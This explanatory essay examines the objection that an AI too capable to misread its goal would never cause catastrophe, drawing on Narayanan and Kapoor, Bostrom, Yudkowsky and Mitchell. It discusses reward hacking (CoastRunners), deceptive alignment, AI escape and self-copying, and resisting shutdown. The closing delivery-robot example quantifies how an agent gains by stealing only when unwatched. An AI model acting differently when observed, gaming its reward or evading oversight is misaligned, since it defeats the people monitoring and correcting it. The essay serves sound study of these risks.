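# "Too Capable to Misread Its Goal": The Misunderstanding Objection in "AI as Normal Technology" Arguments

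## Misspecified goals, the paperclip maximizer and the normal technology view

People who build or use an artificial intelligence (AI) system tell it what to do by writing instructions or by training it toward a target they can measure. If the instructions or the target leave out part of what they wanted, the system has a misspecified goal. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that a very capable AI with a misspecified goal could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, even if nobody involved meant any harm. Misalignment usually means that an AI acts against the intent of its developer or user without an ill-intentioned person causing it to.

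The misunderstanding objection is common. It holds that a catastrophe caused by a misspecified goal would require a very strange machine, one too powerful for anyone to stop yet too dull to grasp what people meant. Its best-known recent defenders are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who make it as part of a wider view of AI as "normal technology". They and their opponents argue largely over two examples, a program that played a boat-racing game and an imaginary machine that makes paperclips.

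### Two ways to misspecify a goal

Ordinary instructions work because the listener fills in what the speaker left out. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, imagined a device that fills in nothing. Its user is in a wheelchair, and the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device makes any outcome the user specifies more likely, but it does not take English, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother and asks for the distance between her and the centre of the building to grow. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies the request. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

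A human rescuer would need neither prohibition, because a rescuer already cares whether she lives. That is also why "get my mother out of the building" sounds safe in English. People never consider the plans they would hate. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The device in the story is not an AI, and in a note from May 2024 he complained that people were citing the story as a claim about what AI systems cannot understand. He wrote that it was about how complex human values are, and so how much a machine would have to value before its wishes matched ours.

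Training can also lead to the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical score called the reward. The training process then adjusts the agent to make behaviour that earned a high reward more common and behaviour that earned a low reward rarer. After enough rounds, the agent is good at collecting reward, but anything the designers wanted and did not score has no effect on the adjustments.

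The standard example of a misspecified goal comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. Their team trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish fast and ahead of the others, but the game awards its points for hitting targets along the route. The team assumed that the score could stand in for winning. The trained agent drove into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

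DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, later used the boat to illustrate a hazard of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it has something to learn from before its first success. These extra rewards can change which behaviour earns the most in total. A known precaution is to give every situation *s* a value Φ(*s*), such as how far along the course the boat is, and to set the bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* at γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. In the simple case where γ = 1, the bonuses add up to zero when the boat circles back to where it began, so it gains nothing from circling. This method, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best strategy unchanged. Reappearing targets do change it, because the boat can collect their rewards again on every lap.

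Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. For a long time, researchers mostly relied on intuition to identify it. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025), a talk that also opens with the boat, proposes a more precise definition. Designers pick a measurable proxy that seems reasonable over some familiar range of behaviour, and reward hacking happens when pursuing the proxy takes the system outside that range and makes it worse at the true objective. Human players mostly try to race, so for them a high score presumably goes with a good finish, but the boat in the lagoon gets a high score without finishing well.

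The boat example provides limited evidence about misunderstanding. The agent received no instructions in words, and its training did not require it to have a concept of a race that it could misunderstand. The example shows that a score can diverge from the purpose it was meant to serve. However, a video-game agent from 2016 cannot settle whether a system that understood the purpose would pursue the score anyway.

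Clark and Amodei's post for OpenAI suggests, among other remedies, training an agent on many similar games so that it could infer a "common sense" reward that favours finishing the race, since racing games typically have that goal. They also noted that this could go wrong, because an agent trained on games where leaving the road does little harm might treat it as minor in a setting where the consequences are serious.

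### The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI, far better than people at achieving goals, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns whatever materials it can get into paperclips. It improves itself and acquires resources because both help it make more. It resists being shut down or having its goal changed because either would mean fewer paperclips. Eventually, without malice, it uses up the matter that people depend on, and then the people. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), a recent retelling, credits the story with shaping AI safety research more than almost any other single idea.

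The paperclip maximizer illustrates two general claims, neither of which involves an AI misunderstanding an instruction. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go together with almost any goal, including one that people would find worthless. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give a system the same intermediate aims, such as gathering resources and staying switched on.

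Many people tell the paperclip maximizer story as one in which somebody asks an AI for paperclips and the AI takes the request far too literally. On the other reading, nobody need have asked for paperclips. The AI pursues them because a design mistake or training that went wrong gave it a goal its makers never intended. Better wording might prevent an AI from taking a request too literally, but it would do little to help if the AI had the wrong goal to begin with.

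The original texts favour the wrong-goal reading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published the story in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he argued that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He thought a superintelligence could well have a single goal that was "completely arbitrary", and gave making paperclips as an example. (He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.) Later in the paper, he explained how a superintelligence could end up with such a goal. A well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the superintelligence transforms first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

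Bostrom's 2003 paper places the danger in the choice of the machine's top-level goal. No customer or manager in the paper orders any paperclips. Bostrom even thought a superintelligence could help with badly worded requests, since people could use it to determine "the real intention of our request". One line fits this reading less well, because it resembles a warning about genies. He wrote that people need to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it".

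Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* came closer to the popular version, with an AI that manages a factory and has the final goal of maximizing paperclip production. But he used a different example for requests that go wrong. An AI with the goal "make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles, which he called perverse instantiation. The paperclip factory illustrated infrastructure profusion, his term for a machine that converts more and more of the world into equipment for its goal. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the chapter, such a clever machine would know what its programmers meant but would still pursue the goal they programmed.

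*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, traces the first mention of the story to a message by Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list, though other accounts credit Bostrom's paper. The entry distinguishes two kinds of failure. In an outer alignment failure, people give the AI the wrong goal. In an inner alignment failure, they try to give it one goal but its internal processes settle on another, which may look completely arbitrary from outside, such as making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Many readers thought the story was about an outer alignment failure, in which an AI is instructed to manufacture paperclips, but Yudkowsky has since said he meant an inner one.

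Yudkowsky's statement about intentions came after the popular version had spread, so it deserves a little caution. Bostrom's 2003 wording needs less because readers can check it directly. Their accounts differ slightly, since Bostrom blamed a mistake by the programmers and Yudkowsky blames whatever happens inside the system as it develops. In both accounts, though, the AI starts out with a goal its makers would not have chosen, and its understanding of English has little to do with the problem.

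The literal-minded version spread anyway, and not only among critics. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), attributes to Bostrom the view that the danger lies in a powerful, nonhuman agent that "lacks common sense". It then presents the paperclip story as a case of a harmless goal and bad programming. Anyone who meets the argument in that form will naturally ask how a machine without common sense could take over the world. Critics who press the question are responding to a version of the argument that people worried about AI did circulate.

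### AI as normal technology

Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Kapoor was a doctoral student there when they wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about how to tell AI that works from AI that does not, published in September 2024. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their long essay "AI as Normal Technology". By their own account, it became the most influential thing either had done. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they announced that they were renaming their newsletter, until then also called AI Snake Oil, and that they planned to publish a book on the framework in 2027.

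"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have effects on that scale. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They describe present AI as a tool and predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, with economic and social effects that take decades to arrive. They also argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They think governments should aim for resilience, the capacity to cope with unforeseen developments, and should avoid trying to restrict powerful AI to a few actors.

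The prediction depends on distinguishing methods, applications and adoption. Methods are general techniques, such as large language models, and can improve quickly. Applications are the products that companies build with these methods, and they take longer to develop because companies have to discover where their products fail. Adoption is slower still, because people must change their habits and organisations must change how they divide up work, sometimes after a change in the law.

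Narayanan and Kapoor support this mostly with examples from history. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from electricity only after they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

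For AI itself, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The survey is more than two years old and covers the first wave of chatbots, so the argument now depends more on the historical parallels. In medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis prediction tool from the health-records company Epic. It looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant that somebody already suspected the illness. They argue that experiences like this are one reason adoption in high-stakes work lags decades behind invention.

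*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* tells readers not to become more sympathetic to the normal technology view because a new model disappoints, or more sceptical because of a breakthrough, since benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. On this account, rapid progress in methods does not count against the view, and benchmark scores can hardly confirm or refute it. The relevant evidence is what organisations let AI systems do, and what happens when they do.

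Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that power must increase too, because people decide what a system may access. Their claim describes what they see as the median outcome, excludes military AI, and does not extend beyond the period of advanced but controllable AI that they describe.

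Narayanan and Kapoor regard their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a person could coherently accept one set and doubt the other. The two meet on misread goals, where their answer is about how organisations adopt technology. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a misaligned system works as its makers designed it or as its user commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what they intended. That definition covers both the badly worded instruction and the badly chosen reward. It fits Yudkowsky's case less well, because there the makers might specify a good goal and still get a system with a different one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the paperclip maximizer as an AI that will "take the goal literally", and they reply that any system so literal-minded would fail in less important jobs long before anyone gave it power.

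## The objection at full strength: a system that misreads commands would never be given power

Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection in a short passage of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, under the heading "Catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk". By a speculative risk, they mean one that further research might show to be zero. They think the fear of an AI catastrophically misreading its orders "relies on dubious assumptions about how technology is deployed in the real world". Their objection is therefore mostly about how organisations deploy AI, and they assume little about how the AI works internally.

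### The testing argument

The passage is in ordinary prose, but the reasoning breaks down into steps:

1. Organisations hand over consequential work in stages. They give a system an important job only after it has performed reliably in less critical ones.
2. To move up a stage, the system has to behave appropriately, and the stakes rise each time.
3. A system that takes commands over-literally, or lacks common sense, will behave inappropriately in one of the early stages.
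4. Its owners will then shut it down and redesign it.
5. So no such system reaches the position of power that the paperclip scenario needs.

This is the testing argument. Narayanan and Kapoor call the staged path in steps 1 and 2 "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology", not just good luck. Step 3 is the only premise about machines.

Step 3 is hard to dispute if the system is literal-minded in general. Suppose it badly misreads one ordinary command in a hundred, the mistakes are independent of each other, and somebody notices every one. The chance of a clean record after *n* commands is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 percent after 100 commands and below 1 percent after 500. A commercial assistant would receive 500 commands very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figures, but their confidence presumably rests on similar reasoning.

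The argument is weaker when failures are rare. By the same arithmetic, a system that goes wrong on one command in a million has a 99 percent chance of a clean record after 10,000 commands. This would hardly matter if the failures were harmless. The serious problem would be failures that came mainly in situations that arise only once the system has a powerful job, because the early stages would barely test for them.

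The argument also assumes that an AI gets power only when somebody grants it. A system that broke out of a low-stakes job would skip the remaining stages. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a case in their discussion of accidents, where an AI agent "escapes" from a relatively inconspicuous company and copies itself, and they classify it as misalignment. Their answer depends largely on defences outside the AI, so they do not rely on the testing argument alone.

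### The robot sent for paperclips

Narayanan and Kapoor replace the all-powerful factory with an errand in which somebody tells a robot to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". If the robot takes this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owner would immediately shut it down and have it redesigned.

The example works because people often say "as quickly as possible" and never mean that the listener should run red lights. Almost any errand through a town would expose a robot that did not know this, so the flaw would appear on the first trip, when the robot controls nothing except itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think this robot would become the paperclip maximizer only if people kept giving it more power despite the flaw, and they see no reason why people would.

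"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that instructions are hard to write. It observes that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much of the effort goes into specifying exactly what they want, and it predicts that specifying tasks will become a bigger part of human work as AI does more of the rest. On this view, people will routinely give machines incomplete instructions, and the market will treat a machine that can't cope with them as a bad product.

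However, the robot is much less clever than the paperclip maximizer that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe, which "will realize" that power and influence would help it make paperclips. A system able to work that out could presumably also foresee the consequences of stealing from a shop. It would pay for the paperclips and stop at the lights, at least for now, so its owner would learn nothing from the errand.

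Narayanan and Kapoor see this too. Right after the robot example, they address what they call a "more sophisticated version" of the worry and answer it differently.

### Deception and single-minded agents

The more sophisticated version is deceptive alignment, in which a system appears aligned during evaluation or early deployment and turns harmful once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading AI models had already shown some deceptive behaviour by April 2025. They write that people who expect superintelligence see such deception as a ticking time bomb, because a superintelligent system would easily defeat any attempt to check whether it was really aligned. They themselves consider it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one".

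Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for this. Developers already look for deception as a standard part of evaluating powerful models. Progress in AI makes deception easier, but it also improves the tools for detecting it. The people looking for deception can also examine the inside of the system, while someone deceived by a human cannot examine the liar's brain. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the value of looking inside depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

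This argument is weaker than the one about the robot, because a literal-minded robot's mistakes are obvious, while detecting deception takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that detection will keep up with deception. They may well be right, but calling deception an engineering problem does not tell us how hard it is, and some engineering problems have gone unsolved for decades. We need experiments to find out whether tests catch bad behaviour.

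Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some designs are more likely than others to produce misalignment. They say that using reinforcement learning to optimize a single, possibly incomplete objective over a long time horizon is "notorious" for this, and their example is the CoastRunners boat.

The long horizon matters because of the discount factor γ, which multiplies the value of a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ. With γ at 0.9, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.003 percent of an immediate one, so the agent has almost no reason to spend 100 steps preparing for it. With γ at 0.999, the same reward keeps about 90 percent of its value. This agent can gain from a long detour, such as finding a lagoon with reappearing targets or, in the hypothetical paperclip scenarios, acquiring resources and influence before making paperclips.

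Narayanan and Kapoor respond that in open-ended, real-world settings, agents of this design "will be more ineffective than they will be dangerous". They do not defend this at length in the passage, but an earlier part of the essay suggests a defence. The boat could catch fire and crash any number of times while it learned, because it was in a game. An agent that books travel or answers customers' complaints cannot learn that way, since its mistakes cost real people money. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting problem the capability-reliability gap and regard it as a major barrier to building useful agents. If they are right, an agent that pursued one crude score in the real world would mostly be bad at its job.

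The phrase "more ineffective than dangerous" leaves room for some danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor call for research into designs that are less prone to specification gaming. They are also describing an agent with one objective and a long horizon. A system that developers train on thousands of shorter tasks, and that does most of them well, is a different case. It is effective, so anyone who thinks it harmless needs another reason.

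### The case in 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor had already challenged the catastrophe arguments in *AI Snake Oil*, seven months before the essay. Chapter 5, "Is Advanced AI an Existential Threat?", includes a section of about four pages called "Rogue AI?". Most of the chapter covers other topics, such as what experts believe, whether progress will accelerate, and whether a global ban on powerful AI makes sense. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that mostly covers legal scholarship, thought the chapter contained Narayanan and Kapoor's two main arguments against predictions of catastrophe only "in inchoate form", and that they developed them properly in later writing.

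The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who studied computer science at Princeton, reviewed the book in *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, published in Understanding AI in October 2024. He called chapter 5 his favourite part and named its outlook the Princeton School of AI Safety. None of the six principles he drew from it is about misread commands, and his review does not mention paperclips. He does report the broader view that AI becomes capable gradually and under human observation, which makes the testing argument plausible.

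The most relevant principle concerns experience. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down or could easily do so. They expect that, beyond a certain point, progress will require "prolonged periods of learning from actual interactions with people". Lee gives the example of Waymo, which took more than a decade to launch its first driverless taxi service, in Phoenix. When he wrote, its cars still needed occasional help from remote operators.

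This strengthens the testing argument. If the book is right, the system would progress slowly through harmless jobs both because companies are cautious and because it needs those years among people to become capable. It would make its mistakes in front of those people the whole time.

Two other principles in Understanding AI's list rule out shortcuts to power. The first shortcut is recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI too quickly for anyone to test it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that programmers have used software to improve software since the first compilers, so they expect a smooth acceleration. Lee adds that Meta had used older Llama models to generate training data for Llama 3.1. The second is superior ability, but the book says there is no reason to expect an AI acting alone to be more capable than people assisted by AI.

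All of this was a judgement about the AI of 2024. The book described artificial general intelligence as a "serious long-term possibility" but said that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet", where the ladder is a series of steps toward more general machines. Anybody using the argument now has to defend gradual progress with newer evidence. Opponents could also quote the book's admission that, until a superintelligent AI exists, people can only speculate about which alignment techniques would stop it from going rogue.

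Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the testing argument more bluntly in an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He understood his opponents to claim that if people get a superintelligent system slightly wrong and switch it on, it will immediately take over the world. He compared this to planning in 1960 to build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, put a thousand people on board and hope it didn't explode. "Of course, that would be stupid," he said. He was calling the imaginary engineers stupid, and did not say there whether the machine would be stupid too.

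### The incoherence argument

Other sceptics do say that the machine would have to be stupid. Their incoherence argument is that one system cannot have both great power and such poor understanding. Any AI capable of taking over the world would have to be good at understanding people, so it would know they did not want the world turned into paperclips.

"AI as Normal Technology" never says that a powerful system must grasp what people mean, though it is easy to read that claim into the essay, partly because of one phrase. In outlining the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized". There they are objecting to the idea of intelligence as a single scale, with mice at one end and superintelligent machines far beyond humans at the other. In their testing argument, they even take for granted that somebody could build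 an over-literal system, since otherwise nothing would fail the tests.

The two arguments can also fail separately. Reckless companies would weaken the testing argument but not the incoherence argument. If a system can understand exactly what people want and still do something else, the incoherence argument's conclusion doesn't follow. The testing argument might still hold, provided the system did so early enough for people to notice.

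The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the best published version of the incoherence argument from 2024 in the journal *Science* (Mitchell 2024). She retells the paperclip story as one about literalism, in which humans did not want the Earth destroyed but "neglected to mention that in the instructions". She gives a similar example from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in which people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that kills much of the population because their instructions were not clear enough about what counts as harm.

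Most cognitive scientists, Mitchell says, would describe intelligence as a complex mixture of general and specialized abilities that mostly suit a particular way of life. She objects that the creatures we know to be intelligent don't fit the picture many AI researchers have, in which intelligence is the power to optimize for a goal and engineers could increase it without changing the goal. In people, the abilities to understand others, coordinate with them and learn from them probably matter more for success than "optimization power" does. She thinks that greater intelligence lets humans see more clearly what others intend, and helps them foresee the effects of their actions and adjust those actions accordingly, whereas the paperclip maximizer gets cleverer without becoming any more considerate.

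This is a good argument that a highly capable AI would not grossly misunderstand what people want, which is one of the two claims the incoherence argument needs. An AI could hardly outmanoeuvre governments and companies without an accurate idea of what the people in them wanted. The second claim is that the AI would act on that understanding, just as Mitchell describes people modifying their actions accordingly. Most people do that because they care, to some extent, about what others want. Mitchell gives no separate reason to expect the same of a machine, and her opponents reject that claim.

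She is also more careful than some who use the argument. She describes how human intelligence differs from that of the imagined machine, but does not say such a machine is impossible. She ends her article by warning that the history of AI has repeatedly disproved people's intuitions about intelligence. She aims this warning mostly at those who predict superintelligence, but it presumably applies to sceptics too.

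The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the objection less carefully. In a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that a system that made paperclips, oblivious to every other goal, would be "artificially stupid" rather than artificially intelligent. In the same sentence he adds that no technologically sophisticated society would ever "invent and empower" one. The first remark is the incoherence argument, or at least a definition of intelligence that produces the same result, but a machine that Pinker would call stupid could still be very good at acquiring steel. The second is close to the testing argument, and the objection would depend on it if someone rejected the definition.

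Ordinary readers also mix the two arguments. In the comments on Lee's 2024 review at Understanding AI, one reader wrote that an AI competent enough to take over the world would know better than to obsess over paperclips. When others objected that motives and abilities are separate, the discussion moved to the development process, which would offer "plenty of opportunities to touch base" and correct misunderstandings. This is the testing argument, which replaced the original claim within a few comments.

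A reader's 2025 comment at Understanding AI states the incoherence argument plainly. The reader complained that people who predict catastrophe imagine an AI "so dumb" that it gets confused about the goals people give it, yet "so smart" that it can carry out the complicated task of wiping everyone out. Another reader replied that the AI in these scenarios is not confused about anything.

That exchange took place under Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Lee himself does not use the first reader's argument. He divides the book's case into three claims: people will build superhuman AI, it will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make it use that power well. He thinks sceptics are too complacent about the first claim. On the third,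 he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that people will not be able to design AI models that predictably follow human instructions.

Lee disputes the second claim, about power, partly by extending a point from the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI systems and don't really design them, so nobody can predict how they will behave. Lee accepts this but thinks the problem extends far beyond AI. He argues that living organisms, wars and elections are also too complex to predict, however clever the predictor, so a superintelligent AI would need slow experiments like everybody else. He also doubts that intelligence brings power as reliably as Yudkowsky and Soares assume, since Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win a world war but the politicians they worked for stayed in charge.

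Lee also suggests in Understanding AI that we ask whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI". He expects rival companies to release similar models within a few months of each other, in which case a rogue system would face opponents with nearly the same tools. The AI advisers would have to be trustworthy enough to help, and Lee thinks people will be able to copy leading models and give the copies different goals. He admits his prediction is uncertain, but it does not require the rogue AI to be stupid, so a reader could drop the incoherence argument and still agree with him.

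### Why people find the objection convincing

Part of the objection's appeal comes from using the products. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that today's most advanced systems seem much more human than writers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky could have anticipated in the early 2000s. One reason is that developers train large language models on human text. Someone who has given a chatbot a vaguely worded problem and got a sensible answer will struggle to take the wish-granting device in Yudkowsky's burning-building story seriously as a forecast.

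The objection also rests on history, and here Narayanan and Kapoor have real evidence. In an earlier paper, they and their co-authors listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk prediction and insurance. Most used decades-old statistical techniques with a few hand-picked variables. Modern methods such as transformers, the design behind large language models, were "nowhere to be found". According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a major reason is safety, because it is hard to anticipate everything a complicated model might do once in use.

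Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of a market that punished carelessness. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture and expanded conservatively, had the best safety record. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and the company had to sell it. They believe safety helped cause these outcomes. But four companies are a small sample, and Tesla's case is inconclusive. Tesla had also been aggressive, and when they wrote, it was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny but was still in business.

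Chatbots show how the process can work even when companies test badly. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. The companies' own tests missed these failures, which were obvious in hindsight, and the public found them in settings where little was at stake. This is roughly what we would expect if the testing argument is right, though it is less reassuring about the companies' ability to find such failures first.

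The argument applies less well to older industries. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes races to the bottom on safety as "historically extremely common" and gives American examples from garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. The harm fell on workers and customers, who could not easily judge how safe a factory or a product was, so companies had little reason to remove the dangers until regulation held them responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to hold AI companies responsible where markets fail, but they think markets will discourage much of the unsafe use anyway because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense".

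Narayanan and Kapoor also give their own counterexample. Social media companies used recommendation algorithms, a kind of AI, on enormous numbers of people and arguably gave safety too little weight. Competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on such algorithms even more, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor say the difference from transport is how easily people can trace the harm. A car crash hurts the manufacturer's reputation at once, but when people blame a social media feed for a problem in society, researchers are still arguing years later about whether the feed caused it.

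*AI Snake Oil* has worse examples. One passage in Goodreads' *AI Snake Oil Quotes* says the American health insurer UnitedHealth pressured employees to go along with an AI's decisions even when these were wrong, and threatened to fire those who disagreed too often. It also reports a simulation in which an automated system falsely warned airline pilots of an engine failure. Three quarters of them followed its advice and shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those who used a paper checklist. Elsewhere the book says companies and governments have many misguided commercial or bureaucratic reasons for using predictive AI that does not work.

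These cases make step 4 of the testing argument look too strong as a general rule. Organisations shut down and redesign systems when people can see the damage, trace it to the system and make the organisation pay. The robot on its errand easily meets these conditions, since the shopkeeper knows who took the paperclips and will bill the owner. UnitedHealth's system met them much less well, because its errors harmed patients, and the employees best placed to report them risked losing their jobs.

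Step 1 also has a weakness, because the stages may not always be small. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one company could become so big that a single failure would be a disaster, and they imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. They consider the concentration of power the bigger problem in such a case. They also acknowledge that AI could spread too fast for regulators to step in. As of April 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, and they called the speed of adoption a key thing to monitor.

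## The reply: a system can understand a goal and not share it

The incoherence argument rests on the assumption that a machine which understands what people want will act on it. People who worry about misalignment have long replied that knowing what somebody wants is different from being motivated by it, and that training may produce the knowledge without the motivation.

### Where a trained system's goals come from

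Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scored well, even where the score doesn't match what the designers wanted. The system may learn a lot about what they wanted, because this helps it predict what they will reward. But it can learn this as a fact about them without adopting it as its own goal, much as a salesman learns what his customers like.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a fear that AI might "misinterpret" commands. On this view, "misinterpret" is the wrong word, because a system can misinterpret a command only if it is trying to follow it. If training never instilled the goal the designers intended, the system lacks that goal rather than misunderstanding it.

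The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrated this with contraception in its 2017 technical agenda, which Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but people who learn this keep their desires and do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent. The analogy is limited because AI developers can explain what they want and intervene when a system departs from it, which natural selection could not do. It shows that a system can understand a goal without sharing it, but it is little evidence of how often to expect this.

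Bostrom's orthogonality thesis extends the point to almost any pairing of intelligence and goal, "with some caveats". The reply to the incoherence argument needs only the much weaker claim that there is at least one realistic way for a capable system to end up with a goal its makers did not want.

People have made this reply on internet forums since the early 2010s. A contributor to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of Richard Loosemore's objections, explains what Yudkowsky expects from an AI with the goal "make humans happy". The AI puts everyone on a dopamine drip, listens to their protests, and understands that its programmers now consider the goal a mistake. "It just won't care", because nobody programmed it to want what they wanted.

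Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the reply its slogan, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett points out that people easily misread the slogan as describing a disobedient genie. Bensinger's genie cares intensely about the objective its programmers wrote down and is indifferent only to what they meant by it.

The argument is a little dated, because programmers do not write an objective into a language model in this way. They compute rewards during training, and the rewards shape the model without necessarily becoming something it pursues. So for current systems, the reply has to be about the tendencies that training strengthens. Whether those tendencies amount to a stable goal is partly an empirical question.

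### A delivery robot with a score

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot to fetch goods from a shop, and takes one point off its score for each minute a trip lasts. If the robot pays for the goods, the trip takes 20 minutes and scores −20. If it steals them, the trip takes 8 minutes and scores −8, or −100 if somebody catches it. The company wants the robot to pay every time, but the score reflects this only through the penalty for getting caught.

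Let *p* be the chance that somebody catches a theft. The average score for stealing is then

−8(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = −8 − 92*p*.

This beats −20 whenever *p* is below 12/92, or about 13 percent. A robot that cannot tell one trip from another gets the best score by always stealing when *p* is below that value and always paying when it is above. The calculation is the same whether or not the robot understands that the company objects to theft.

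Suppose the robot can tell when somebody is watching, and that a watcher always catches a theft. It can pay on the watched trips and steal on the rest. If a share *p* of trips is watched, its average score is −20*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = −8 − 12*p*. This is better than the −20 it would average by always paying, unless every trip is watched.

| Share of trips watched | Always pays | Always steals | Steals only when unwatched |
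|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −20 | −12.6 | −8.6 |
| 20% | −20 | −26.4 | −10.4 |
| 50% | −20 | −54 | −14 |
| 90% | −20 | −90.8 | −18.8 |

A bigger penalty does not solve this. If getting caught scores −1,000, the robot that treats every trip alike should stop stealing once the detection rate passes about 1.2 percent. The selective robot never incurs the penalty, so its score stays the same.

A real robot would have to guess whether anybody was watching. Suppose somebody watches half the trips and the robot guesses correctly 80 percent of the time, whether or not anyone is there. Of the trips it judges unwatched, one in five is actually watched. That is above the 13 percent threshold, so the robot does best by always paying. If its accuracy rises to 90 percent, the figure falls to one in ten, and it does better by stealing on those trips. The scoring is the same in both cases, so the robot starts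 stealing because it has become better at understanding its surroundings.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a similar pattern. They built four environments with misspecified rewards and varied the agents' capability, for instance through longer training or less noisy observations. The more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the weaker ones. In some cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability and the true reward fell sharply. This supports the claim that greater ability can widen the gap between a score and its purpose, though it does not show that any of the agents understood the purpose.

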